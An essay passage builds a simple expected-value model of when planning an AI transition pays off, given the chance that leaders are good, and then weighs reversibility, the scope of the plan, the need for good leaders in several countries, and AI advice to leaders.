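### How good leaders have to be

Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and an unplanned transition would score 50 whoever is in charge. A planned one would score 70 under good leaders, who use the powers it gives them roughly as intended, and 10 under bad ones. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of leadership.

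Planning then gains 20 points under good leaders and loses 40 under bad ones. If *G* is the gain, *L* the loss and *p* the chance of good leaders, planning is worth it on average when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 20 and *L* = 40, the threshold is 40/60, or 0.67. Planning would require fairly high confidence that leaders are good, because the harm from planning under bad leaders is twice the benefit under good ones.

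Now suppose bad leaders also make the unplanned transition 25 points worse, so that it scores 25. The plan still scores 10 under them, so having a plan now loses 15 points. The threshold falls to 15/35, or 0.43.

| | Good leaders | Bad leaders | Chance of good leaders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 70 | 10 | |
| Unplanned, if leaders make no difference to it | 50 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Unplanned, if bad leaders harm it too | 50 | 25 | 0.43 |

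Someone who thinks the chance of good leaders is 50% should reject the plan in the first case and accept it in the second. Planning scores 40 on average in both cases, while not planning scores 50 in the first and 37.5 in the second. So distrusting politicians isn't enough reason to reject planning. A critic also has to believe that a plan gives bad leaders much more opportunity to do harm than they would have anyway. That is plausible for a plan that puts all advanced chips under joint control, but much less so for a requirement to report accidents.

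If a plan restrains bad leaders more than it empowers them, *L* is negative and planning is worthwhile however bad the leaders are. Constitutions work partly on this principle. Some parts of a plan for AI could also restrain leaders, such as a rule that no official acting alone can give orders to a military AI.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model treats a plan as permanent, but people may be able to cancel one that goes wrong. In the case with a threshold of 0.67, if there is an even chance of cancelling the plan in time, and cancelling cuts the loss from 40 to 5, the average loss is 22.5 and the threshold falls to 0.53. But rivals will trust a plan less if anyone can easily leave it, and that lost trust could outweigh the benefit of being able to cancel. If it halved the gain under good leaders to 10, the threshold would rise to 0.69, slightly higher than for the permanent plan.

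The scope of the plan matters too. Suppose that a modest measure, such as a shared system for investigating AI accidents, gains 5 points under good leaders and loses 2 under bad ones. It breaks even with only a 29% chance of good leaders. If the chance is 50%, the modest measure gains 1.5 points on average, while the full plan in the first case loses 10. If the chance is 90%, the full plan gains 14 and the modest measure only 4.3. People who agree on what each proposal would gain or lose under good and bad leaders could therefore still prefer different proposals, because they disagree about how likely their leaders are to be good.

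An international plan may need good leaders in more than one country. If the United States and China each have a 70% chance of good leadership, and the two are independent, the chance that both have it is 49%, which is below one threshold in the table and above the other. Leadership also has to stay good for as long as the plan lasts. A ten-year treaty would cover at least two American presidential elections, and a successor might be very different from the president who signed it.

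The model also takes the quality of leaders as given, although the transition will partly determine who they are. A new agency with power over all advanced AI would attract people who want such power. If that cut the chance of good leaders from 70% to 55%, the case for creating the agency would be weaker. A race like the one Armstrong and colleagues modelled would also affect who leads, because a cautious chief executive may lose to a bolder one. With either an agency or a race, we can't simply choose good leaders first, especially if their records are as hard to interpret as Easterly and Pennings found. Legislatures, courts and a free press are useful partly because they limit the damage when we choose wrongly.

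Finally, leaders may get better advice from AI, which would help most with those who mean well but make mistakes. Suppose there is a 60% chance of good leaders, a 20% chance of well-meaning but incompetent ones and a 20% chance of selfish ones. If planning gains 20 points under good leaders and loses 40 under the others, as before, it loses 4 points on average. If AI advice turned half of the incompetent leaders into good ones, planning would gain 2 points on average. But selfish leaders could also use the advice, perhaps to find opponents or plan a coup. If that raised the loss under selfish leaders from 40 to 60, planning would lose 2 points on average.

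Good advice also helps only if someone acts on it. An AI system could warn leaders faster and with better evidence than a human adviser, and it might be harder to intimidate. But Born warned senior officials about the financial system years before the crisis, and OpenAI's staff warned its executives months before the hacking began. In both cases, the people in charge did too little.
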